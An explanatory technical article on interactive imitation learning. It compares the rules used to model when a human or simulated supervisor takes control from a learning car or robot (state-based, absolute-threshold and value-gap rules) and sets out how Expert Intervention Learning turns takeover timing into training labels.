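# Value-gap threshold models of expert intervention in interactive imitation learning

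## Learning from a supervisor who can take over

Imitation learning is the practice of training machines from human examples of a task. In interactive imitation learning, a person watches an automated controller at work, usually one for a robot or a vehicle, and trains it by giving feedback that changes how it acts. In one common form, the person gives feedback by taking the controls.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive itself along a hallway while a person stood ready to take control. The person let the car drive itself until it drifted towards a wall, then took over, steered it back to the middle and returned control. Each run lasted 50 to 70 steps and covered 10 to 15 metres.

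The person in this scene is the supervisor, and the policy under training is the learner. In an intervention, or takeover, the supervisor takes control from the learner. A non-intervention is a step at which the supervisor leaves the learner in control. In many experiments the supervisor is a program, called a simulated expert, because a program does not tire and the rule it uses to intervene is known exactly. Several algorithms assume that supervisors intervene when the value of the learner's action is too low, so they need a definition of an action's value.

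### States, actions and values

At each time step the car is in a state s, which consists of its position, heading and speed, and the layout of the walls around it. It takes an action a, such as a steering angle, and ends up in a new state. A policy π is a rule that picks actions from states. Each step earns a reward, a number for how well that step went, and the aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average. In imitation learning, however, nobody writes the reward down. As Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, the objective often exists only in the teacher's mind, and the learner has to rely on the teacher's feedback.

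The return adds up the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 0 only the next moment matters, and with γ near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions of three quantities built on the return:

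- The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy picks every action.
- The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, whatever the policy would have done there, and following the policy afterwards.
- The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

Suppose the car earns 1 for every step without a crash and nothing after a crash, with γ = 0.9. Endless safe driving is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The car is close to a wall. If it steers away, it stays safe forever. If it holds its course, it earns its reward for this step and the next, worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and then hits the wall. Suppose the policy steers away 90% of the time in this state, drives faultlessly everywhere else, and never returns to this state. The state value is then 0.9 × 10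 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 9.19.

| Action near the wall | Rewards | Q(s,a) | A(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer away | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 10 | +0.81 |
| Hold course | 1, 1, 0, 0, … | 1.9 | −7.29 |

The state value here is 10 under a supervisor who always steers away, and holding course has an advantage of −8.1. The value gap is this advantage with its sign reversed, or the value of the supervisor's action minus the value of the learner's action in the same state, both under the same value function. The gap between the same two actions would be close to zero in the middle of an empty hallway, since either leaves plenty of time to correct. Wang and colleagues make the same observation about the driving game Enduro, where moving left or right matters only when a collision is near.

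The discount factor γ affects how early a mistake shows up in these numbers. If a turn commits the car to a blocked corridor and a crash after twenty rewarded steps, then with γ = 0.9 the turn is worth 8.8, against 10 for staying safe, a loss of 12%. With γ = 0.99 it is worth 18.2 against 100, a loss of 82%. Two supervisors who foresee the same crash can disagree about how bad the turn is because one discounts future rewards less.

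(Some papers work with costs instead of rewards. A high Q is then bad, and every comparison changes direction.)

### Why copying demonstrations goes wrong

The simplest way to learn from a skilled driver is to record their driving. Behavioural cloning uses the recording to fit a model that predicts the driver's action from the state.

Imitation is difficult because the learner's actions determine which states it meets next. Good drivers seldom get close to a wall, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get away from one. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, encountered this problem with a small drone flying through a forest. Their pilots dodged trees early, so most of the training examples showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The trained controller was less careful and sometimes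 headed for a tree at closer range than any pilot had, where it needed a hard turn that the data did not include.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic measure of how a learner's mistakes compound. If the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε on the states that the demonstrator visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a run of T steps. The number grows with the square of T because a mistake at step t may push the learner into unfamiliar states, where all of the remaining T − t actions can be wrong too. Adding up ε(T − t) over the whole run gives about T²ε/2. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes per run is 0.1 if mistakes have no effect on later states, and about 5 if the first mistake makes every later action wrong.

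*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth in performance loss is partly an effect of how the learner is scored. The paper replaces the count of wrong actions with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the demonstrated action. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the performance loss then grows only linearly with the length of the run. The paper also shows that interactive methods cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the available policies. The result requires that the learner be able to represent the demonstrator's policy.

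That seems to remove much of the reason for having a supervisor in the loop only when the learner can match the demonstrator's actions in a very strict sense, which is feasible for a choice among a few buttons but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run if the learner is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state, even in systems that naturally damp out disturbances. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid it. Compounding errors therefore remain a concern for physical machines.

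### Labels on the learner's own states

The best-known remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced. The algorithm first fits a policy to the supervisor's demonstrations of the task. It then runs that policy, and the supervisor labels every state the policy visits with the action he or she would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data, fits a new policy and repeats. The data soon include the learner's typical mistakes, each with a correction. In a racing game whose track floats in space, cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were so similar. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track.

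DAgger's guarantee has the form uTε, which is linear in the length of the run, T, for a fixed u. The factor u is the largest value gap that any action can create, meaning the most value that one wrong action can lose if the supervisor makes every decision after it. Foster and colleagues call it the recoverability parameter. If the supervisor can always repair the learner's last mistake, u is small and DAgger does well. If one bad action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee can again grow quadratically with T.

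The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct. People find it hard to label actions while the learner is driving, because their own commands have no effect. When Ross and colleagues used DAgger on the forest drone, pilots who could not feel the drone respond turned much too far, and they reacted late to movements they had not chosen. The team added a line to the camera image to show roughly where each command would lead, and let the pilots label recorded footage at a third of its real speed.

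Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared teaching by demonstration with teaching by after-the-fact labels. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations by remote control, then added 40 more demonstrations for one policy and after-the-fact labels for 40 runs for another. The policies trained partly on labels succeeded about 40% of the time, and those trained on demonstrations alone about 60%. Five of the students then drove the arm and afterwards tried to reproduce their own commands through the labelling screen. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm.

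Poor labels are probably only part of the explanation. The learner's mistakes also led to positions that required complicated recoveries, and Laskey and colleagues found that the policies trained on labels fitted held-out examples less well. When a program supplied the labels in a simple grid world, and the learner was flexible enough to copy it, the two approaches performed equally well. That suggests that human factors matter, although a grid world is very different from a robot arm, and ten students is a small sample.

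### Who decides when control changes hands

An obvious response is to let supervisors take control when they have something to demonstrate. DAgger partly allows this through an optional setting in which a weighted coin toss decides, at each step, whether the supervisor's action or the learner's takes effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this works poorly for human drivers, because a steering wheel that works only some of the time feels like one that responds late, and people who sense that they have lost control tend to over-correct. In their driving tests, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the learner's share of control rose, and they hypothesized that this mechanism was the cause. Their alternative gives the supervisor uninterrupted control from takeover until the supervisor hands it back.

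Under human-gated control, the person decides when control changes hands. Under robot-gated control, the learning system decides, usually by calling for the supervisor when some measure of its own uncertainty passes a threshold. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) explains that human gating uses a person's ability to anticipate trouble but requires someone to watch the whole time. Robot gating spares the supervisor that work but may request help at the wrong moments. In one of the paper's simulated drives, the car in front turned suddenly and the human supervisor saw a need to step in, but the uncertainty measure did not trigger a request for help. In another, it triggered a request on a curve that the supervisor believed the learner could handle.

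Only a human-gated takeover is evidence of what the supervisor thought of the learner's driving, because a robot-gated handover depends on a threshold that an engineer chose.

In some takeovers the supervisor only presses an emergency stop, which ends the run and leaves the learner no correct action to copy. Ross and colleagues let their drone pilots force an emergency landing purely as a safety measure. But the stop itself can also serve as training data. Spencer and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn from just a signal of whether the learner's behaviour was good enough. Their guarantee bounds the learned policy's errors, measured against those good-or-bad labels, by the errors of the best available policy in hindsight plus a term that shrinks as training goes on. The guarantee is therefore weak if none of the available policies fits the labels well.

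### What and when

Suppose the small car drives itself for 55 steps, and the supervisor then takes over for 15 and returns control. The 15 steps of human driving are demonstrations like any others, so an algorithm can copy them.

The other 55 steps contain no human action and show only that the supervisor could have stepped in at each one but waited until the 56th. Spencer and colleagues note that this part of the record is hard to use because nobody has stated the supervisor's criterion for stepping in. Perhaps the first 50 actions were good and the last 5 bad, or perhaps all 55 were mediocre and the supervisor tolerated them until the wall was close. The turn toward the wall may have come at step 40, with the supervisor slow to notice, or the supervisor may have been looking elsewhere until step 54. All of these accounts fit the record, but each would label the learner's actions differently.

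To choose among them, an algorithm needs an assumption about why people step in. One possible assumption is that the supervisor takes over when the value gap, the difference in value between what he or she would have done and what the learner is doing, exceeds some margin. In a simpler variant, the supervisor steps in whenever the value of the learner's action is below a fixed threshold.

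## Three forms of the takeover rule

Researchers have modeled the supervisor's decision to take over in three ways. In HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues, the supervisor takes over when the learner enters a state that looks unsafe. Expert Intervention Learning uses a fixed threshold on the value of the learner's action, and *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a margin on the value gap. Later papers sometimes describe one of these rules in the terms of another, but the rules can lead to opposite decisions at the same moment.

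### HG-DAgger: leaving a permitted region

Kelly and colleagues write P for the permitted set, which contains the states that the supervisor judges to be safe. A gating function g decides who is in control:

g(x) = 1 if x is outside P, and 0 if x is inside P.

Here x is the full state, which the supervisor can see. The learner receives only an observation o, which in their driving task consists of the car's position, heading and speed, the distances to the lane edges, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. The car then executes

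π_i(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o),

where π_H is the supervisor's policy and π_N is the learner's policy in training round i. Since g is either 0 or 1, the formula switches between the two drivers and never blends them. HG-DAgger trains only on the supervisor's actions from steps where g = 1.

This rule has no value function, and the learner's action does not appear in g, so the rule treats a learner about to brake the same as one about to accelerate in the same state. We also learn very little about people from it, because P is whatever the supervisor thinks it is, and any pattern of takeovers that depends only on the state would fit.

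HG-DAgger does compute a threshold on the learner's uncertainty, which may be one reason people read too much into the rule. The learner is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn the same task and whose outputs the system combines. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, had proposed using disagreement among such networks as a stand-in for danger, because skilled drivers' recordings contain few dangerous states and the networks disagree most where data are rare.

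Kelly and colleagues compute the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs and keep its main diagonal, which holds the variance of each output. The length of that vector is the learner's doubt. With two outputs, steering angle and speed, this gives

d = √(variance of steering² + variance of speed²).

Menda and colleagues let the learner act only when its doubt was low enough, but left the engineer to choose the threshold. Kelly and colleagues estimate it from human behaviour. Each time the supervisor takes over, the system logs the learner's doubt at that moment. When training ends, the threshold τ is set to the mean of the last quarter of the log (the last 10 entries if there were 40 takeovers), because these entries come from learners that most resemble the finished one. States with doubt of at most τ form the estimated permitted set.

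Because τ is an average, some of the takeovers used to compute it will normally have happened at lower doubt, in states that the estimated set counts as permitted. So the threshold does not reproduce the supervisor's decisions even on those takeovers. It is used to predict where the finished learner will drive well, and does not trigger takeovers during training.

It does that job well in simulation. The task was to weave between stationary cars spaced about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. The learner began with 10,000 recorded human actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five further rounds. Kelly and colleagues then started the learner from similar positions inside and outside the estimated permitted set, always at 4 to 5 metres per second and with the next car in each lane less than 8 metres ahead.

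| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated set | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.63 s |
| Outside it | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.74 s |

The collision rate was 12 times higher outside the set, and the departure rate was 20 times higher. The team also used doubt to classify points on 40 random road layouts as free or occupied, and τ was close to the best cut-off. Tripling τ marked dangerous areas as safe, and dividing it by three marked safe areas as dangerous.

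On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger learner had no collisions or road departures in its first 5,000 samples. The DAgger learner had one of each, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that these data are too limited to support strong statistical conclusions.

All of this is evidence that the learner drives badly where doubt is high, but not evidence of why the supervisors took over. The experiments did not compare doubt at takeovers with doubt at moments when the supervisor held back.

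Later papers interpreted HG-DAgger's rule in terms of values. Spencer and colleagues list it in a comparison table as identical to their own rule, which covers actions as well as states. In *How To Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) derive a value-gap rule, call the behaviour of HG-DAgger and several robot-gated methods "somewhat similar" to it, and suggest that this similarity explains why those methods work. Kelly and colleagues never assumed that their drivers were comparing values, though the interpretation may be reasonable.

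### Expert Intervention Learning: an absolute bar

Spencer and colleagues start from a set G of good-enough state-action pairs. The supervisor leaves the learner in control while its current pair (s,a) is in G, even if the supervisor would have acted differently. As soon as the pair leaves G, the supervisor takes over and steers back into G.

Using state-action pairs lets the rule distinguish between two learners that take different actions in the same state. Close to a wall, for example, steering away may be good enough while holding course is not. HG-DAgger's rule is the special case in which every action is good enough in a permitted state and no action is good enough in any other state.

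To make G learnable, Spencer and colleagues describe it with a cost function and an absolute bar B:

Q(s,a) ≤ B for every pair in G, and Q(s,a) > B for every pair outside it.

With rewards instead of costs, the supervisor takes over when Q(s,a) falls below B. The algorithm turns these inequalities into penalties on a learned Q, and the learner then picks the action with the lowest cost.

Q here is a score that separates acceptable state-action pairs from unacceptable ones. Spencer and colleagues assume no reward function, so Q is not an action value in the usual sense, and its values need not add up over time as expected returns do. On their small car, an action is one of 64 short planned paths, each about 3 metres long. The score is a weighted sum of path features, such as whether the path crosses a boundary, how sharply it bends, and how far it is from obstacles and from the intended route.

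For a learned score, the bar B is arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every score and to B changes no decision. Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. Their simulated supervisor uses a scoring function fixed in advance. It takes over when the score of the learner's action rises above B and keeps control until the score drops below B again, so the choice of B determines how tolerant the supervisor is.

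The human supervisor in Spencer and colleagues' experiments had no numerical score to go by and was told to intervene as consistently as possible, based on likely collisions and jerky steering. The researchers acknowledge that people have no precise internal score and argue only that people behave much as if they did.

An absolute threshold does not depend on what the supervisor could have done instead. If the car is so close to a wall that all 64 paths hit it, every path may fall on the wrong side of the threshold, including the one the supervisor would pick.

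### RLIF: a value gap

Luo and colleagues compare the learner's action with the supervisor's. Their rule gives the probability of a takeover in state s:

P(takeover in s) = β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

The symbols mean the following:

- π(s) is the learner's action in state s, and π_exp(s) is the action the supervisor would take there.
- Q_ref is the reference value function, by which the supervisor judges both actions. It gives action values under a reference policy, π_ref.
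- δ is the margin, the largest value gap that the supervisor tolerates. Luo and colleagues call it the supervisor's confidence level. A supervisor with a small δ steps in over slight mistakes.
- β is the response probability, the chance of a takeover when the gap exceeds the margin. Luo and colleagues suggest a value close to 1, such as 0.95.

The number β sets both of the supervisor's error rates. With β = 0.95, the supervisor misses 5% of the steps that call for a takeover and takes over needlessly on 5% of the steps that do not. If each step is an independent draw, the supervisor completely misses a gap that lasts three steps only once in 8,000 times. But over 50 steps of faultless driving, the chance of at least one needless takeover is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A simulated supervisor of this kind is almost never late but often takes over when it doesn't need to. An attentive but slow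 human would tend to take over late but rarely without need.

Luo and colleagues separate the judge's value function from the supervisor's own policy because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. In one of their experiments, a person uses a 3D mouse to help a robot arm fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The person may see immediately that the peg is heading for the wrong place but still be clumsy at correcting it. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* with the example of Usain Bolt's coach, who does not need to run faster than Bolt.

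The separation has two odd consequences. First, the rule compares the learner's action with the one the supervisor would take, which may be far from the best. If the best action is worth 10, the learner's 7, and a clumsy supervisor's 7.5, the gap is 0.5. A supervisor with a margin of 1 would not step in, even if they could see that the learner was doing badly. Less skilled supervisors therefore intervene less, other things being equal. Second, both values are based on π_ref acting from the next step on. A supervisor could rate their own first move highly because an excellent driver would follow it up well, although no excellent driver is available.

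In simulation, the learner's performance depended heavily on the quality of the reference value function. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with supervisors of different skill and reference value functions of different quality, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference optimal controller. The weakest supervisor scored only about 20 when it controlled the robot itself. With a reference value function trained on data from a controller that scored about 10, this supervisor's learner reached 34. With better reference functions, it reached 67 and then 103. The most skilled supervisor's learner scored only slightly higher, 109, with the best reference function. Scores varied widely between runs when the reference function was poor, but better functions clearly led to higher scores. A weak supervisor can be enough if the reference value function is good, at least when the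 supervisor is a program that follows the rule.

Luo and colleagues also give a relative version, which they found effective in practice. It replaces the margin with a factor α, for example 0.97:

α × Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)).

If values are positive, the supervisor takes over when the learner's action is worth more than 3% less than the supervisor's. The tolerated gap is then 0.3 when the supervisor's action is worth 10, but only 0.06 when it is worth 2. The relative version also depends on where zero lies. If both drivers would choose the same action and it is worth −10, the left side is −9.7, which is greater than −10, so the rule triggers a takeover even though there is nothing to correct. The fixed-margin version avoids this problem because shifting every value by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged.

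Other researchers have used the value gap too, with different letters and different judges.

| Work | Takeover condition | Whose values |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | V(s) − average Q(s, learner's action) > ε | The supervisor's own |
| Liu and colleagues | Q(s, supervisor's action) − Q(s, learner's action) > p | The supervisor's own |
| Luo and colleagues | Q_ref(s, supervisor's action) − Q_ref(s, learner's action) > δ, with noise | A separate reference policy's |
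| Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* | Q*(s, supervisor's action) − Q*(s, learner's action) > B | An optimal policy's, which the supervisor also follows |

The letter B is easy to misread because Pronovost and colleagues use it for a margin, while Spencer and colleagues use it for an absolute threshold.

These works also differ in what the rule is for. Luo and colleagues offer it as a model of a person, and concede that it may not fully represent real behaviour. For Xue and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, it is a design choice, and a program computes the gap and switches control. Liu and colleagues derive the rule by comparing two losses. If the learner keeps control, the loss is the value gap. A takeover can also lose value, because it gives the learner another state in which it must imitate the supervisor, and imitation sometimes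 fails. If imitation fails at most 1% of the time and a failure loses at most 100 units of value, the average loss is at most 1, so the supervisor should step in when the gap exceeds 1. This argument is about how a supervisor should behave, and people may not behave that way.

Each of these rules depends only on the current state and the learner's action in it. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules Markovian and disputes them using recordings of human takeovers.

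### Distance between actions

Simulated supervisors often follow a simpler rule that needs no value function. It goes back to Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, who measured the distance between the learner's steering angle and a reference driver's, and compared it with a preset threshold. Menda and colleagues write the condition for leaving the learner in control as

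‖a_learner − a_exp‖² ≤ τ,

where the left side is the squared distance between the two actions. (This τ is a distance and has nothing to do with the doubt threshold in HG-DAgger.) The rule is still current: *TubeDAgger* (2025) restates it as the basis of a family of robot-gated methods, in which a separate model predicts whether the distance will be too large, so that the supervisor need not supply an action at every step.

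Luo and colleagues used action distance to simulate the supervisors for HG-DAgger and DAgger, citing Kelly and colleagues. But in Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger experiments, the human drivers decided for themselves when a state was unsafe, and the gating function does not compare actions.

The substitution can affect the results, because HG-DAgger's score depends heavily on the takeover rule. On the walking robot, with the most skilled supervisor, HG-DAgger scored 54 under the action-distance rule and 113 when takeovers came at random and covered 85% of the steps. On a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, with a mid-level supervisor, the order reversed, with 60% success under action distance and 29% under random takeovers. The random supervisor probably supplied far more demonstrations, so these differences can't be attributed to timing alone.

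Two actions can be far apart yet similar in value. A driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and these very different steering angles may be equally good. Xue and colleagues describe a learner that wants to overtake a slow car when a cautious supervisor would stay behind it. A supervisor who steps in whenever the learner's action differs from their own will never let it overtake, while one who judges by value will allow it if the expected return is high enough.

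Small distances can also be unsafe. Menda and colleagues point out that a steering error that is harmless in open space may be dangerous next to a wall, so any single threshold is too strict in open space or too lax near a wall. They therefore require low doubt as well as a small distance. Zhang and Cho's measure also ignored the brake, so a learner that steered exactly like the reference driver but failed to brake would have had a distance of zero.

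Xue and colleagues prove a related worst-case result. Under a value-gap rule, each action that the supervisor tolerates loses at most ε, so the shared system's return falls short of the supervisor's by at most about ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Their bound for a rule that compares actions grows with 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The bounds are not directly comparable because the two thresholds have different units, but the guarantee for comparing actions worsens much faster as γ approaches 1.

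### Two states where the rules disagree

Suppose a supervisor always knows the best action and would take it, both value rules use the same value function, and there is no noise. In a safe state, the car is in a wide, empty hallway and the learner starts on a pointless detour. The best action is worth 10 and the learner's 7. In a nearly lost state, the car is skidding towards a wall. The best action is worth only 2, since a crash is likely whatever anyone does, and the learner's 1.8.

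| State | Best action | Learner's action | Value gap | Absolute bar of 5 | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 7 | 3 | No takeover | Takeover |
| Nearly lost | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | Takeover | No takeover |

Under the absolute bar, the supervisor takes over in the skid, where a value of 1.8 is too low, but not in the detour, where 7 is good enough. The margin reverses both decisions because the learner gives up 3 units of value relative to the supervisor in the hallway but only 0.2 in the skid.

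The two rules are related by a line of algebra. The value of the learner's action equals the value of the supervisor's action minus the gap. It is therefore below the bar B exactly when

value gap > Q(s, supervisor's action) − B.

An absolute bar therefore acts like a margin that changes from state to state. In the safe state, the margin is 10 − 5 = 5, so the learner can lose up to 5 units of value before the supervisor takes over. In the nearly lost state, the margin is 2 − 5 = −3. The best action has a gap of zero, which exceeds −3, so the supervisor would take over even if the learner chose it.

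Under an absolute bar, some states lead to a takeover whatever the learner does, because even the best available action is worth less than the bar. The learner may not be responsible for the state, since the skid could have started on a patch of oil. In a good state, a bad action can still trigger a takeover. If the learner in the hallway had chosen an action worth 4, the supervisor would have stepped in. HG-DAgger's rule depends only on the state, so its supervisor would presumably take over in the skid but not in the detour, whatever the learner was about to do in either place.

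Under a value-gap rule without noise, the supervisor takes over only when the learner's latest action is worse than the supervisor's by more than the margin. A learner that matches the supervisor is never interrupted, however desperate the situation, because a bad state is not itself a reason for a takeover.

Luo and colleagues' relative version gives a third result. With α = 0.97, it triggers a takeover in both states, because 9.7 is more than 7 and 1.94 is more than 1.8.

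The absolute bar predicts that a person will grab the wheel in the skid and let the detour pass, which is easy to imagine. Pronovost and colleagues raise a similar concern about the gap rule they use in most of their experiments. It can trigger in any state, whereas a human may be quick to step in where safety is at stake and much more relaxed elsewhere. A fixed margin can represent such a person only if mistakes in dangerous states also lose more value. They often do, as when a car holds its course close to a wall, but in the skid most of the value is already gone.

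## How Expert Intervention Learning labels what the supervisor lets pass

An absolute threshold divides the steps of a run into acceptable and unacceptable, but these labels can't be read off a recording, because the supervisor reports no scores and the log records only who was in control at each moment. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed inferring the labels from when the supervisor takes over, a method they called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). The 2021 paper of that name adds a counterexample to HG-DAgger and an experiment with an inconsistent supervisor.

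### From a recording to labels

Take again the run in which the car drives itself for 55 steps and the supervisor then drives for 15. EIL assumes that the trouble began shortly before the takeover. It marks the last part of the learner's driving, a fraction α_L, as bad, and everything before that as good enough. The supervisor's own steps are corrections. In the car experiments, Spencer and colleagues chose α_L so that the bad part was 15 steps long:

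| Steps | In control | Label | Constraint on the learned cost Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Learner | Good enough | Q(s,a) ≤ B |
| 41–55 | Learner | Bad | Q(s,a) > B |
| 56–70 | Supervisor | Correction | Q(s,a) < Q(s,a′) for every other action a′ |

Here α_L is 15/55, or about 0.27. If the takeover had come after 30 steps, α_L would have been 0.5 with the same 15 steps. In a run without a takeover, every step counts as good enough.

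The number 15 reflects how the car plans more than how quickly the supervisor reacts. Each of the car's 64 possible actions is a planned path 15 steps long. The car carries out the first command of the path it rates best, observes where it is, and plans again. Spencer and colleagues argue that by the time the car reaches a bad state, it has usually been planning to go there for about 15 steps, which is much longer than the supervisor's reaction time.

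These labels are guesses. If the turn that caused the trouble came at step 40, EIL labels it good enough, and if the driving was fine until step 50, EIL labels ten harmless steps bad. *MILE* (2025), which describes a later intervention-learning method, objects that no earlier method, including the one that constrains action values, models why the supervisor chooses not to step in. EIL does assume that the supervisor holds back because the learner is doing well enough, but it assigns labels based only on timing.

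A second fraction, α_E, lets EIL mark the beginning of the supervisor's own driving as bad. A person who takes over when the car is almost touching a wall may steer perfectly, but the car should never have been there. Those steps then carry two compatible labels, bad and correction. The supervisor's action has to score above B and below every alternative, so every action in that state scores above B. EIL can therefore represent the skid from the previous section, where nothing the learner could do was good enough. Spencer and colleagues found that α_E = 0 worked fine with a skilled supervisor.

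### Turning labels into penalties

The most direct measure of error would be the number of constraints that the learned cost breaks. But that number changes in jumps, so an optimiser cannot tell whether a small adjustment is helping. EIL instead charges for the size of each violation, using what is known as a hinge loss:

- For a good-enough step, the penalty is max(0, Q(s,a) − B).
- For a bad step, it is max(0, B − Q(s,a)).
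- For a correction, it is the sum of max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)) over the alternative actions a′.

Suppose B is 0. A good-enough step with a score of −0.3 gets no penalty, and one with a score of 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.4. A bad step with a score of −0.2 gets a penalty of 0.2. If the supervisor's action scores 0.5 and three alternatives score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the penalty is 0.3, because only the first alternative scores lower than the supervisor's action. This last penalty does not depend on B.

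The total is

ℓ = ℓ_B + λℓ_C,

where the bounds loss ℓ_B collects the penalties on good-enough and bad steps, ℓ_C collects those on corrections, and λ sets their relative weight. Spencer and colleagues used λ = 1, and report that very large or very small values slow learning because they waste half of the feedback. Removing ℓ_B altogether turns EIL into HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections and discards the rest. Any comparison between the two methods is therefore a test of how much the guessed labels are worth.

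One reviewer of the 2020 paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues objected that corrections can conflict. If the supervisor passes an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, one correction requires left to score lower than right, and the other requires the reverse. No cost function can satisfy both as strict constraints, but the hinge version penalises neither if left and right have equal scores, both below every other action. The learner can then go either way, as the supervisor's behaviour suggests it may. The remaining danger is that a car that replans at every step might switch sides partway through.

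### A score and not a value

In reinforcement learning, action values obey the Bellman equation. With rewards, it says that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

Q(s,a) = r + γ × (average value of the next state).

The equation lowers the value of an early mistake that leads to a later disaster. In the earlier example, a turn into a blocked corridor led to a crash after twenty rewarded steps, and the crash lowered the turn's value from 10 to 8.8.

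EIL's Q does not obey the Bellman equation, because EIL has no rewards to put into it. It is called Q only because the learner picks the action with the lowest Q, much as a reinforcement learner picks the action with the best value. To trace a bad outcome back to earlier actions, EIL uses the bad window, whose length an engineer sets by hand, where reinforcement learning would use the Bellman equation. If the supervisor takes over 18 steps after the turn into the corridor, the turn falls outside the window and EIL labels it good enough. The learned Q can then score the turn as bad only by generalizing from other examples.

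Giving up the equation allows the score to be any differentiable function, from a weighted sum to a neural network. It only has to put each step on the correct side of the bar and, where the supervisor has shown an action, give that action the lowest score. For the car, the score has five weights, one for each of the four path features described earlier and one constant. The constant adds the same amount to all 64 paths, so it never affects which path is chosen, but the bounds loss needs it to put the bar in the right place.

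The features make up for some of the missing foresight because they describe the next three metres of road, so a path that will hit the wall in ten steps already looks bad when the car selects it.

### The training loop and its guarantee

EIL trains in rounds. In each round, the current learner drives until the run ends or the supervisor takes over, and the algorithm splits the recording into labelled steps. It adds these to the labelled steps from all earlier rounds and refits the score on all of them. At the end, it returns the learner from the round that did best on validation data.

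This is DAgger's procedure with different labels. Formally, Spencer and colleagues treat a takeover as the end of the run, with the learner stuck in that state for the remaining steps. Otherwise the record would mix states the learner reached by itself with states the supervisor brought it to. This also penalizes an early takeover more than a late one. In a 70-step run, a takeover at step 21 counts as 50 steps outside the good-enough set, and a takeover at step 61 counts as 10.

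The guarantee rests on the notion of regret. Let ℓ_i(θ) be the average loss of a set of weights θ on the states that the learner of round i visited. After N rounds, the average regret is

(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ_i) − min_θ (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ).

The first term is the average loss of the learners that drove, each measured on its own states. The second is the average loss of the single set of weights that does best in hindsight on all those states together. For strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) losses, refitting on all the data makes the regret shrink at a rate of about 1/N.

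Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one of the N learners has an expected loss on the states it visits no greater than the loss of the best fixed weights plus the average regret. The best learner cannot do worse than the average of all N, which by definition equals that sum. If the best fixed weights would have lost 0.05 and the average regret is 0.02, some learner loses at most 0.07. This learner may not be the last one, so EIL checks them all on validation data.

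The theorem holds for any convex loss, so it applies to each part of the total separately. With the bounds loss alone, it gives the result on emergency stops mentioned earlier. With the corrections loss alone, it covers HG-DAgger, but a learner can copy the supervisor's recoveries nearly as well as possible and still need rescuing on every run. With both losses, the theorem bounds their weighted sum.

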